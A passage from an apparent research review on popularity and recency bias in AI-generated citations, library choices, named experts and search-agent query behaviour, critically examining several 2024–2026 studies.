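Liu and colleagues also ran a small test in which GPT-5.1 filled 599 of the gaps with live web search. They measured the tone of the new sentences, and contrasting citations made up 10.2% with search and 10.9% without it, compared with 33.4% in the original sentences, which the team had chosen to include equal numbers of each purpose. They did not measure the popularity, age or social distance of the papers that GPT-5.1 cited with search, and they did not test the other five models. They nevertheless conclude that the differences they found arise when the model writes, rather than from limited retrieval. The test supports that conclusion for tone, but it does not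 show whether search would have led GPT-5.1 to less famous papers.

### The effect of counting only references that exist

A fabricated reference has no citations to count, so the figures from both Algaba studies and from Liu and colleagues cover only references that matched a real paper. Excluding fabricated references can make a model look more biased than it is, because models reproduce famous references more accurately than obscure ones, as Niimi's citation thresholds also suggest.

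Suppose a model attempts ten references on lichen dating, five to famous papers and five to obscure ones, and gets 90% of the famous ones and 20% of the obscure ones right. After a check removes the incorrect references, an average of 4.5 famous papers and one obscure paper remain. Famous papers then make up 82% of the list, compared with half of the attempts.

82% is the relevant figure for a researcher who checks every reference and deletes the fakes, because they will read only the references that remain. But it is too high as a measure of which papers the model tends to choose.

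GPT-4's fabrications follow this pattern. In the machine-learning study, the human references were least cited in the places where GPT-4 invented a reference. Comparing GPT-4's real references with all the human ones therefore slightly overstates the citation gap, because only the human set includes these hardest places. When Algaba and colleagues looked only at places where GPT-4 had named a real paper, the difference in medians fell from 1,326 citations to 1,257, so the choice of places explains little of the gap.

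GPT-4 may also have tried to cite obscure papers in those same places and garbled the references. The team told GPT-4 which of its references did not exist and asked for replacements. This raised the share of real references from about 65% to 86%, and the new references had nearly the same distribution of citation counts as the first batch. This is only partly reassuring, because the replacements had to pass the same existence check.

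In a harsher test, their larger study compared GPT-4o's real references for each paper with the same number of the paper's most-cited human references. If GPT-4o produced 12 real references for a paper with 30, for example, they were compared with the 12 most-cited of the 30. This treats GPT-4o as if the references it lost were its most obscure ones, which is close to the worst case. The gap still appeared in the medians, and it was statistically significant in every field except history, philosophy, geography, geology and medicine.

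Philosophy had only 15 papers in the sample, so its non-significant result provides very little evidence either way. Medicine was one of the largest fields, so a small sample probably doesn't explain its result. The evidence for a bias beyond the effect of fabrication is therefore weaker in medicine than in biology or physics, for example. GPT-4o may still have been biased in medicine, because the test probably overcorrects.

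Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the existence filter isn't the main cause of the measured bias. If it were, the models that lost the most references should look the most biased. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost the fewest, with 82% of its references matched, and had the largest citation gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost the most, with 39.5% matched, and its contrasting references were less cited than the human ones. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the models differ in many other ways. But the gap also persisted in the 12,556 passages for which the human authors and all six models had at least one matched reference. In those passages, supporting references from four of the models were 3.7 to 4.7 times as highly cited as the human ones.

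Together, these checks suggest that the filter exaggerates the bias but doesn't create it. It's hard to say by how much, because when a model gets a reference wrong, nobody can look up the citation count of the paper it would otherwise have named.

### Whether generated references are newer or older

Fabrication also explains most of an apparent contradiction about the age of the references. The larger study by Algaba and colleagues found GPT-4o's references were newer than the human ones, while Liu and colleagues found their models' references were older.

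The newer dates in the first case came from fabricated references, which a model can give a recent year without knowing any recent papers. GPT-4o's real references had the same median year as the human ones. Liu and colleagues dropped unmatched references, so they did not count the fabrications. The earlier study of machine-learning papers had a similar result. GPT-4's real references were older than the human ones, and its fabricated references had dates closer to those of the human ones.

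Real references matched the human ones in age in one study and were older in the other two. The age of the source papers probably accounts for much of this difference. The larger study used papers from 1999 to 2021, so GPT-4o's training data could include everything they cited. The papers in the other two studies appeared after the cutoffs of the models tested on them (apart from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 in the machine-learning study), so these papers could cite work that was not in the models' training data.

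Even the matching median is a little misleading, because GPT-4o named too few papers from before 2000, too many from 2000 to 2012, and too few from later years. Papers from the middle period were old enough to be well known and recent enough to be relevant to most of the sample.

### Asking for recent work

If models remember recent papers less well, asking for recent papers should produce more fabrications. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested this on ten small and mid-sized models with 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. One prompt asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic (the "seminal" version), and the other asked for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. Each model answered each prompt three times, and software looked up the references in three databases.

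All ten models did worse on recent work. Naser reports that 74.1% of references failed the check under the "recent" prompt and 55.0% under the "seminal" one. The difference ranged from 12 percentage points for GPT-5-mini to 24 for Llama 4 Scout.

Those two rates don't fit the rest of the audit. Of its 69,557 citations, 29,028 (41.7%) failed the check, and an overall rate can't be lower than both of the rates that make it up. Most of the failure rates for individual models, which range from 11.4% to 56.8%, are also below 55%. The most likely reason is a second task, described in the appendix, in which the models picked five papers from a supplied list. The framing rates probably cover only the references that models wrote from memory, and the other rates probably cover both tasks.

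The number of responses supports this reading. Excluding a control condition, each model gave 1,212 responses. The memory task accounts for 606 (101 topics, two prompts and three repetitions), leaving 606 for the list task. At five papers each, the list task would yield 3,030 citations per model. GPT-5-mini produced only 3,555 citations in total, so perhaps 525 came from memory. Its failure rate of 11.4%, the lowest in the audit, may therefore be a very poor measure of how accurately it cites from memory. Naser gives no breakdown by task, so the published figures can't confirm this.

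References could also fail the check without being invented. The software scored each reference from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched a database record, and counted anything under 80 as hallucinated. About 58% of the failures scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another model look up 75 references in that range on the web, and 71 turned out to be real. Counting every reference in that range as real lowers the overall failure rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. The rates of 74.1% and 55.0% use the threshold of 80, so many of those failures are probably real papers with some details wrong.

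The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, because every model showed the same direction and it fits the evidence on dates from the other studies. References that passed Naser's check were 11.7 years old on average, and those that failed were 10.5. A user who asks for recent papers to avoid the classics will probably have to delete more of the list.

Naser also reports a strong popularity bias. The median verified reference had between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model, while the medians for the four fields were between 50 and 100. But the prompts asked for influential papers and significant advances, so a human expert would also have chosen papers far above the median. The other studies provide much better evidence of bias because they compare the models' references with those of human authors.

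The list task may distort these medians too. They were highest for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. These two models had the fewest citations and therefore, by the reconstruction above, the largest share of citations from the supplied lists. In both model families where Naser compared sizes, the larger model had a slightly lower median (1,036 against 1,133 for GPT-5, and 630 against 675 for Llama 4). That is the direction expected from *Galactica*, but the differences are small and the data are mixed.

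In the audit's control condition, the instructions told the models not to cite anything, and none did. Naser reports that no model produced citations unprompted and infers that fabrication comes from the request to cite, but the result shows only that the models followed instructions.

### Using agreement between models as a filter

Naser proposes a simple way to catch fabricated references, which is to ask several models the same question and keep only the references that at least three of them give. Of the titles that only one model named, 16.5% matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% of those that two models named and 95.6% of those that three or more named. Asking a single model three times worked nearly as well. Of the references that came up in at least two of the three runs, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those that came up once.

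The reasoning behind the filter is sound. Two models will rarely invent the same reference because so many plausible ones are possible, but several models can cite the same real paper because they learned it from similar text. The 95.6% figure may still be too high for references written from memory. If Naser's counts include the list task, some of the agreement comes from models choosing among the same supplied papers, which were presumably real.

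The filter is also likely to favour famous work. Suppose each of three models has a 30% chance of naming the famous lichen review and a 10% chance of naming the recalibration, so a single model is three times as likely to name the review. If the models' answers are independent, all three name the review 2.7% of the time (0.3³) and the recalibration 0.1% of the time (0.1³), which makes the review 27 times as likely to be named by all three. Real models share much of their training data, so their answers aren't independent and the increase would be smaller. If they always named the same papers, the review would still be only three times as likely to be named by all three.

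Naser doesn't report how highly cited the agreed references were, so the audit can't show how large this effect is, but it does offer some indirect evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 overlapped least with the other models and had one of the lowest median citation counts, 362. The two GPT-5 models had the highest medians and agreed most with each other, sharing 54% of the titles that either named. Naser also observes that most models converge on a common set of well-known references. The supplied lists could have produced part of this pattern, particularly for the GPT-5 models. A direct test would use only memory answers and compare the citation counts of real references that three models named with those of real references that only one named.

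The 95.6% figure also doesn't account for the real papers that the filter discards. About one in six of the titles that only one model produced was real, and a little-known paper such as the recalibration is more likely to be in that group than a famous one. Looking up each reference in a bibliographic database would remove most fabrications without requiring several models to produce the same title.

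## Court cases, software libraries and experts named from memory

People also ask language models to name court cases, software libraries and experts, and the value of a well-known answer depends on which they ask for. A lawyer may need an obscure ruling because it binds a particular court, while a programmer is often better off with a widely used library.

### Court cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, put more than 800,000 questions about US federal cases to four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They sampled 5,000 cases each from the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts, where most cases start.

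The 14 tasks ranged from confirming that a case exists to stating its central holding. The team checked the answers for nine of them against legal databases. For the other five, it asked each question twice and counted contradictions, which misses any error a model repeats. On the checkable questions, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

The team measured the prominence of Supreme Court cases by PageRank, which scores a case highly when many other cases cite it, especially if those cases are themselves much cited. Models made fewer errors on more prominent cases. For every model except Llama 2, the error rate fell much more steeply from around the 90th percentile, so errors were rarer for the most prominent tenth even compared with other Supreme Court rulings.

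The models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was chief justice, and the most on the Court's oldest and newest cases. Courts and commentators have had decades to discuss the Warren Court's rulings but little time to discuss recent ones. But Dahl and colleagues plot age and prominence separately, so it's unclear how much of the Warren Court's advantage comes from its many famous cases.

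The models also did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. Part of this gap reflects how easy the answers were to guess rather than how famous the cases were. One task asked which court had decided a case, and the citation in the question showed the level of the court. That left one possible answer for a Supreme Court case, 13 for an appeals case and 94 for a district case. The comparison by PageRank avoids this problem because all the cases come from the same court.

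Among the appeals courts, the models did well on the influential circuits that include California and New York. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. A court's standing among lawyers evidently does not reliably predict how well models do on its cases.

Most of these tasks measure what a model knows about a case the user has already named, not which cases it would suggest. Asking who wrote the majority opinion is a closer test of popularity bias, because the model has to supply a name. All four models named a few justices far more often than those justices had written opinions in the sample. Some tended to name the most recognizable justices, but PaLM 2 favoured John McLean, who is better known for his dissents.

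These error rates are out of date, because current frontier models store far more than these four did. Prominent cases may still have an advantage, since even Gemini 3 Pro recalled popular facts more reliably than obscure ones in tests by Calderon and colleagues.

### Software libraries

A library is ready-made code that a program can import. Python programs list their imports, so researchers can see which libraries a model chose without asking it.

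In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks that named no library. Each model used only 32 to 39 distinct libraries across all the tasks. The researchers compare this with the more than 7,000 Python libraries that were each downloaded over 100,000 times in one month, and conclude that the models' choices lack diversity.

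The benchmark's own solutions are a better baseline, and they use only 34 libraries. By that standard, the models used about as wide a range of libraries as the tasks required.

The overuse of particular libraries is stronger evidence of a bias. NumPy, the standard library for numerical work, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. That count may be inflated, since each model answered every task three times. But in up to 45% of the tasks where a model imported NumPy, the reference solution did not use it. The team told the models to use an external library, which could have encouraged unnecessary imports, but it found similar preferences with less strict prompts. These figures are clearer evidence of a habit than of mistakes, because a solution can differ from the reference and still be good.

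Twist and colleagues also asked for the initial code of five new projects, 100 times per model, because a project's first libraries tend to stay in it. Across the benchmark and these projects, they found four areas where the models neglected libraries that were gaining stars, the bookmarks that users give projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, faster than the models' usual choices:

| Type of work | Usual choice (year it appeared on GitHub) | Faster-growing alternative |
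|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | pandas (2010): 58% of tasks | Polars (2020): none |
| Charts | Matplotlib (2011): 57% of tasks | Plotly (2013): one task |
| Web server | Flask (2010): 88% of responses | FastAPI (2018): 9% |
| Distributed computing | Dask (2015): 52% of responses | Ray (2016): 16%; Celery (2009): 0.4% |

The models differed widely around these averages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose FastAPI more often than Flask (48% to 39%), while five of the eight models never used FastAPI. Most of Ray's share came from Qwen-2.5-Coder, which used it every time.

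The models' preference for Dask in distributed computing also doesn't fit a simple bias toward popular or old libraries. Ray and Celery both have more GitHub stars than Dask, and Celery appeared on GitHub six years earlier. Dask works closely with NumPy and pandas, so it may appear more often in the data-science code the models learned from. Stars, like page views and citation counts, are only a rough measure of how often something appears in training data.

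Star growth is also a strict baseline, since a library can gain users quickly and still be the less common choice. The study did not sample human programmers starting the same projects, so it shows that the models favoured established tools, but not that they did so more than people would.

In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) gave six models 112 Python questions from the help site Stack Overflow, without telling them to use a library. The answers contained 87 distinct libraries, of which 36 come with Python and 47 need separate installation. Those 47 had a median of 6,962 stars and a median age of 95 months (nearly eight years).

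The team says some models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, didn't skew towards either highly popular or niche libraries, because their choices were close to the overall median. But that median covers only the libraries the six models chose, not all Python libraries, so being close to it doesn't show that the choices were typical. The median also counts each library once, however many answers it appeared in, which hides how heavily the models relied on a few. The questions date from 2018 to 2023, so older libraries may have suited many of them.

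### When the default is the better choice

Choosing an established library is often sensible. Many people have found its bugs and written about how to fix them, and a colleague is more likely to know it. A model's training data probably also contains more correct examples of how to use it. Twist and colleagues acknowledge that familiar libraries often make generated code more reliable and more compatible with other systems.

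The Stack Overflow results support this case, because the models chose libraries with much the same qualities that a programmer who wanted a safe choice would look for. The typical library depended on only one other package and scored 23 out of 30 on SourceRank, a measure of a package's quality and upkeep. Counting each model's choices separately, Latendresse and colleagues found that 164 of 181 licences were permissive, meaning that they allow reuse with few conditions.

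A popular default becomes a problem when it conflicts with what the user needs. Twist and colleagues tested this on five programming projects, such as a low-latency trading platform, where speed or close control of the computer matters and Python is a weak choice. Python was still the most-used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors.

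The models had the relevant knowledge. When asked to rank languages for the same projects, they seldom ranked Python highly and sometimes left it out. Yet a model's top-ranked language was the one it used most in only 7 of the 40 cases. Users may therefore get better advice by asking for a comparison of languages than by asking for code and accepting whatever language it comes in. However, the prompts asked only for initial code, and programmers sometimes write a first version in Python before moving to a faster language.

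Popular defaults matter less in existing projects. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 code changes that AI coding agents had proposed to real projects. The agents imported libraries in 29.5% of the changes but added a new one to the project in only 1.3%, or roughly 350. They drew on a diverse set of libraries, whereas earlier tests had found narrow preferences.

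Much of that diversity probably comes from the projects, because an agent working on a program built with FastAPI will normally keep using FastAPI. The roughly 350 changes that added a library are a better test of which libraries the agents choose on their own, though the existing code still limits what will fit.

### Physicists

The simplest test for popularity bias toward people is whether a model recognizes their names. In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for profiles of 100,000 physicists and checked the research areas, affiliations and collaborators listed. The models recognized highly cited physicists more often, and their answers agreed most for those with over 10,000 citations.

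Among physicists with similar citation records and career stages, those with a Wikipedia page were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to be recognized. Men were also more likely to be recognized than women with comparable records, although there was no significant gender gap on Wikipedia after the same adjustment.

Liu and colleagues tested whether Wikipedia pages cause recognition by looking at 53 physicists whose pages appeared between the training cutoffs of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5. Getting a page raised a physicist's chance of being recognized by an estimated 27 percentage points relative to similar physicists, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 37. This is good evidence that new text about a person affects whether a model recognizes them, but weaker evidence about Wikipedia in particular, because people often get a page after winning a prize or appearing in the news, which also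 produces other text about them.

Naming experts is harder than recognizing them, because the model has to supply the names. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, published at the KDD data-mining conference, asked 22 models for lists of physicists and compared the names with the American Physical Society's publication records. They sorted physicists by citations into four bands: the bottom 50%, the next 30%, the next 15% and the top 5%. They then measured how closely each list matched the field:

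parity = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|

Here *p* is a band's share of the list, *q* is its share of the field, and the sum runs over the four bands. A perfect match scores 1. The models averaged between 0.31 and 0.44, so 56–69% of the names on a typical list would have to come from a different band for the list to match the field.

Low parity shows that the lists don't resemble the profession. Because the prompts asked for "leading scientists", it doesn't show that the models favoured famous people more than the request warranted. A list drawn entirely from the top 5% would answer that request well and would score only 0.05. The models' lists were more mixed than that, partly because some tasks asked for early-career physicists or for people similar to a randomly chosen one.

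The requests for a particular career stage give a better indication. The models had to name early-career physicists in one version and senior ones in the other, and for 21 of the 22 models, only 42–56% of the names fitted the stage requested. A model that named senior physicists both times would score about 50%, so many of the models may have done roughly that.

Simple ways of getting more varied names did not help much. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random, changed the names from one run to the next, but the people on each list had career records about as similar as before. When Espín-Noboa and Méndez asked for women only, the lists came closer to the field's spread of prominence, but fewer of the names belonged to real physicists. That would be expected if the model had to go beyond the names it produces most reliably.

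With web search turned on, two Gemini models named physicists whose careers were slightly more similar and who were less diverse in gender and ethnicity, as inferred from their names. The team suggests that search favors people who are easy to find online, and that these people are more often senior or based in wealthier countries.

The wording of a request can also matter. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, the third audit in the same series, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) tested 43 models in six disciplines and varied details such as the language and location in the prompt. Location had the most influence on diversity. Prompts mentioning Japan produced accurate but homogeneous lists, skewed towards highly productive researchers, while prompts mentioning South Africa produced more names that failed verification.

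A model has less need to rely on remembered names when the prompt describes the candidates. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) tested seven models in a randomized experiment and found that ratings and price drove their choice of physician.

### Training after pretraining

After training a model on a large body of text, developers usually train it further on examples of good answers to instructions (instruction tuning) and on human ratings of its answers. This could narrow the range of cases, libraries and experts it names. Raters may prefer names they recognize, and training would then reward the model for giving them.

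The range could shrink even if the raters had no such preference. Suppose a model, when asked for a web library, names Flask 60% of the time and FastAPI 40%. If further training makes it always give its most likely answer, Flask's share rises to 100%, even though the model has lost no information about FastAPI.

Twist and colleagues suspect that developers strengthened models' preference for Python, either by including extra Python in the training data or by encouraging it in later training. Python did not have the most contributors on GitHub until 2024, so an even sample of GitHub code should have produced a more balanced mix of languages. Their experiments tested only finished models, so they can't separate the effect of the training data from that of later training.

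*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) compared models with and without instruction tuning and found an effect in the opposite direction, though on a different kind of bias. Instruction tuning reduced bias in how models treat named entities, such as people and organizations, while greater model size increased it. But a model could treat a famous company and an obscure one alike when a prompt names both, and still mention only the famous one when a user asks for an example.

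The effect of later training on the variety of examples is therefore still unsettled. Researchers could test it directly by giving one model the same open-ended requests before and after each stage of training, then comparing how many different names it produces and how well known they are. The OLMo models would suit this test because their training text is public, so researchers could also check the names against it.

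## When models search and what they search for

The information a search agent already has influences whether it searches and the queries it generates, so a famous source can gain an advantage before any retriever ranks a page.

### Deciding whether to search

Models rely on search more than they used to. In *AX is the New AEO*, Finder, Elovic and colleagues (2026) estimate that the share of an answer drawn from memory on questions about businesses fell from about half with GPT-4.1 to 14% with GPT-5.6. Their company rates how easily AI agents can read websites.

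Whether a model searches depends partly on how the user words the question. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five models 200 questions about news from after their training and 200 textbook questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the textbook ones. They searched on 98–99% of the news questions that contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", but on 77–82% of those without one. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions, although it was right on 38 of the 39 it looked up.

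The lichen question has no time cue, and its subject is old even though the best paper on it is new. The study doesn't show how often a model would search for an answer to a question like this, because all of the unfamiliar questions in the study came from the news.

When models do answer from memory, they seem to choose questions they can answer correctly. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) asked four models 783 questions about facts from before their knowledge cutoffs. GPT-5 mini answered 52% correctly with search turned off. With search available, it was right on 94% of the questions it chose not to look up.

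Amani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from real user prompts, where answers written without search scored higher for factuality than answers written with it. This evidence is weaker because prompts that don't trigger a search may be easier, and the team didn't test whether searching would have improved those answers.

Developers can also influence whether a model searches through its system instructions. OpenAI's o4-mini searched on 634 of 1,000 prompts under its own instructions and on 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat. Giving GPT-5.3-chat the instructions of o4-mini raised its searches only from 140 to 169, so most of the difference between the two came from the models themselves.

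These studies mostly judge the decision to search by whether the answer was correct, which is a less useful test for a reading list. If a model lists five famous papers on lichen dating, they can all be real and relevant, so nothing may prompt it to search for newer work.

### Looking up a paper by name

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested how well search makes up for gaps in a model's memory. They gave three models with web search the titles and lead authors of 931 papers in four fields, and asked for each paper's entry in BibTeX, a file format for reference details such as authors, journal and page numbers. Because the models were given the papers, the test doesn't measure which ones they would suggest.

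The papers came in three tiers. The popular ones were among the most cited from 2010 to 2022, with medians of 500 to 3,567 citations depending on the field. The low-citation ones were in the bottom quarter for their journal or conference, with medians of 0 to 7. The recent ones appeared in 2025 or 2026, mostly after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The table gives the percentage of details each model got right:

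| Model | Popular | Low-citation | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 81.4 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.4 | 77.8 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1 | 86.8 | 83.4 |
| All three | 92.7 | 82.0 | 65.0 |

GPT-5 wrote 49 entries without searching, and 48 of them were for popular papers, which is 12.2% of the popular papers. It got 85.1% of the details in those 49 entries right. That is somewhat below its average for popular papers, but the study didn't repeat the entries with search, so it's unclear whether searching would have helped. Skipping the search can be sensible for a well-known paper, because it saves time and money and the details of a published paper rarely change.

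The models consulted more sources for low-citation or recent papers than for popular ones, but their accuracy still fell. GPT-5's median rose from 30 sources to 64–66, and Claude's rose from 10 to 13.

Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the decline to a heavy reliance on parametric memory. Memory probably helps with popular papers, but new papers are also harder to find online. GPT-5 got 59.7% of the details right for AI papers from 2025 and only 34.6% for those from 2026. Both groups appeared after its October 2024 cutoff, so missing memory can't explain that drop. Gemini's much smaller decline also suggests that a good search system can make up for most of what a model doesn't remember.

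Their proposed fix is clibib, a tool that fetches a paper's record from bibliographic databases. In the better-performing version, the model writes an entry using web search, clibib fetches the official record, and the model corrects its entry against it. This raised accuracy from 83.6% to 91.5% and the share of entirely correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. It introduced errors into only 0.8% of the details that had been right.

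The gain may be smaller in ordinary use. The test looked up papers by the web address or permanent identifier already in its records, while a user may have only a title. The team had also used clibib to compile many of the correct answers. When GPT-5 and Claude had to find the identifier themselves and then call the tool, their accuracy rose from 80.9% to 85.3%.

### Searching to confirm a guess

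A model can decide to search and still write a poor query. Kale also asked 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. GPT-5 answered 71% correctly with its own search tool and 91% with a separate Google search pipeline, so most of the answers could be found by searching. Kale attributes most of the failures to badly worded queries and poor choices of source, though the limit of two searches per question left little chance to try again.

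An agent can go wrong by searching only for an answer it has already guessed. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) investigated this using BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that OpenAI designed to require long web searches. It first gave six models four attempts at each question without search tools. Each model answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of the questions correctly from memory in at least one attempt.

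Next, the team let the models search a fixed collection of documents after removing everything that supported the right answers. The average success rate was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models without tools. The team concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm their own ideas and respond poorly when they find no confirmation. Differences between the prompts may explain part of the drop. The prompt for answering without tools told models to make their best guess when unsure, while the standard search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that drops a guess it can't confirm may be following that instruction.

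The team also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model tested, more than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved document, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. When a search returned a document supporting the right answer, the models used it less than a third of the time.

Amani and colleagues found that in real conversations, by contrast, only a small fraction of the words in chatbots' queries came from the model's memory, although that fraction also grew over successive searches. Ordinary users usually name what they want, so an agent can reuse their words, whereas a BrowseComp question gives clues to its target without naming it. The two measures also differ, because an idea that first appears in a model's reasoning may be deduced from the question rather than remembered. A request for reading on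 lichen dating falls between these cases, since it names the topic but not the papers.

### Questions that memory can't answer

LiveBrowseComp tested agents without this help from memory, using 335 new questions that depended on facts published in the previous 90 days. The facts came from six regularly updated sources covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. It excluded widely reported events, which a model might learn about through later training, and facts that could still change, such as a film's total box-office takings.

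Trained annotators turned these facts into multi-step puzzles. One example asks for the title of a short film and gives clues about its two production companies, one of which shares its name with a budgeting method from the 1970s. Reviewers rejected a puzzle if it had a second valid answer, if older pages contained all the evidence, or if any of three testers solved it within 30 minutes.

Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, all 11 agents did worse than on BrowseComp. These are average scores over four attempts, in percent:

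| Agent | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
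| GLM-5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |

The paper's abstract gives the drop as 25–40 points, but the drops in its results range from 13.8 to 35.8. The abstract also says that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance. This claim is too strong, because the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.74 and the four closed models took the top four places on the new test.

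Harder questions probably don't explain the drop. People using only web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. But the size of each agent's drop doesn't closely follow how much it already knew. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the older questions from memory and GLM-5.1 only 23.3%, yet GLM-5.1's score fell slightly more. All the agents also used the same search service, so gaps in its coverage of new pages could have lowered every score.

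The agents also searched differently. On BrowseComp, they settled many questions after very few steps, as they would if one or two searches had confirmed a guess. On the new questions, few searches were that short. The recalibration is recent and little known, like the facts in this test, so an agent would probably need a longer search to find it too. But the agent may stop early if it finds the famous review first.

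A longer search doesn't necessarily keep turning up new information. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) examined long searches by GPT-5 and two other agents and found that the number of new facts per search fell rapidly over the first three searches, then fluctuated. The paper concludes that the agents failed to adapt their queries to what they had learned. Part of the decline could also be because the easiest facts to find come first.

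### How a suspected answer changes the query

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested the effect of a suspected answer in fictional worlds, where a model can't remember the right one. Each world had 19 to 29 short documents about invented people and events. An agent could search the documents by keyword and open them one at a time.

One question asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents support the right answer, Dagny Vantiel, and three support a wrong one, Maren Corvane. In one version, the user asks only the question. In the other, the user adds a belief that the answer is Maren Corvane and asks the agent to check. The queries below are invented to show the difference this could make:

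| | No suspected answer | Suspects Maren Corvane |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Tannerholt Meridian Tables author | Maren Corvane Tannerholt Meridian Tables |
| Name and title words shared with a document supporting Corvane | 3 | 5 |
| Name and title words shared with a document supporting Vantiel | 3 | 3 |

The search tool returns at most three documents. With the first query, documents on both sides have a similar chance of appearing. With the second, the three that support Corvane can take up all the results, so the agent never sees the evidence for Vantiel. This can happen even if the retriever doesn't favor expected answers.

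Two OpenAI models behaved similarly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's queries containing the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%. It found evidence for the right answer in 20.5% of trials, down from 76%, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy also fell, by 42 points, following a similar pattern.

Among the other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 found the opposing evidence about as often as before, but their accuracy still fell 15 to 22 points, so better queries alone would not have fixed their mistakes.

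The size of the effect depends on the search tool. In a keyword search, any query that repeats a name does better, so Xiao and Yu can't separate a preference for confirming evidence from a habit of copying the user's words. The model may also have been deferring to the user. When the agents had to state their own hypothesis before searching, accuracy rose or fell by less than 10 points, and the change was statistically clear only for GLM-5. But these hypotheses were about invented people, so the models had no training text about them to draw on, and the result doesn't show how strongly a model would stick with a famous paper it remembers.

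An instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 23 to 40 points in four of the six models that received it. It made little difference to Sonnet 4.6, whose accuracy had not fallen in the first place, and lowered MiniMax M2.5's accuracy by 10.5 points.

### How early results steer later searches

Xiao and Yu also varied the order of the same three documents on the first page of results. Putting the document with the wrong answer above the one with the right answer made nine of the ten models more likely to give the wrong answer, by 8 to 66 points. For the tenth, Claude Fable 5, too many responses were missing to tell. The models had only three tool calls, so they had little chance to recover from a bad start. When they received all the relevant evidence in full without having to search, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

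Earlier unproductive searches can also make an agent less likely to change its approach. The team gave agents either a history of ten unproductive searches or a neutral history of the same length. Eight of nine models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the unproductive history. The switching rate fell by 4 to 17 percentage points for seven of them, and from 87% to 23.5% for Qwen3-Next.

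Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, ran a public research agent twice on each of 36 debatable claims, showing it the supporting documents first in one run and the opposing documents first in the other. Both runs began with the same query, but by the fourth round, 63.9% of the pairs had different queries and 75% had different sequences of chosen documents. Some of this may be ordinary variation in how the agent words its queries, but the order clearly affected what it read. Over the first two documents, changing the order shifted the average direction of the evidence by 0.58 on a scale from −1 (fully opposing) to 1 (fully supporting).

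Their audit compares the documents an agent read with the whole pool it could have read. Each document has a score on that scale, and the target is the average for the pool. A simple average of the documents the agent read can miss this target, because the agent was more likely to choose some documents than others. The audit corrects for that:

estimate = m̄ + (1/*K*) Σ (*Y* − *m*) / (*N* × *p* × *s*)

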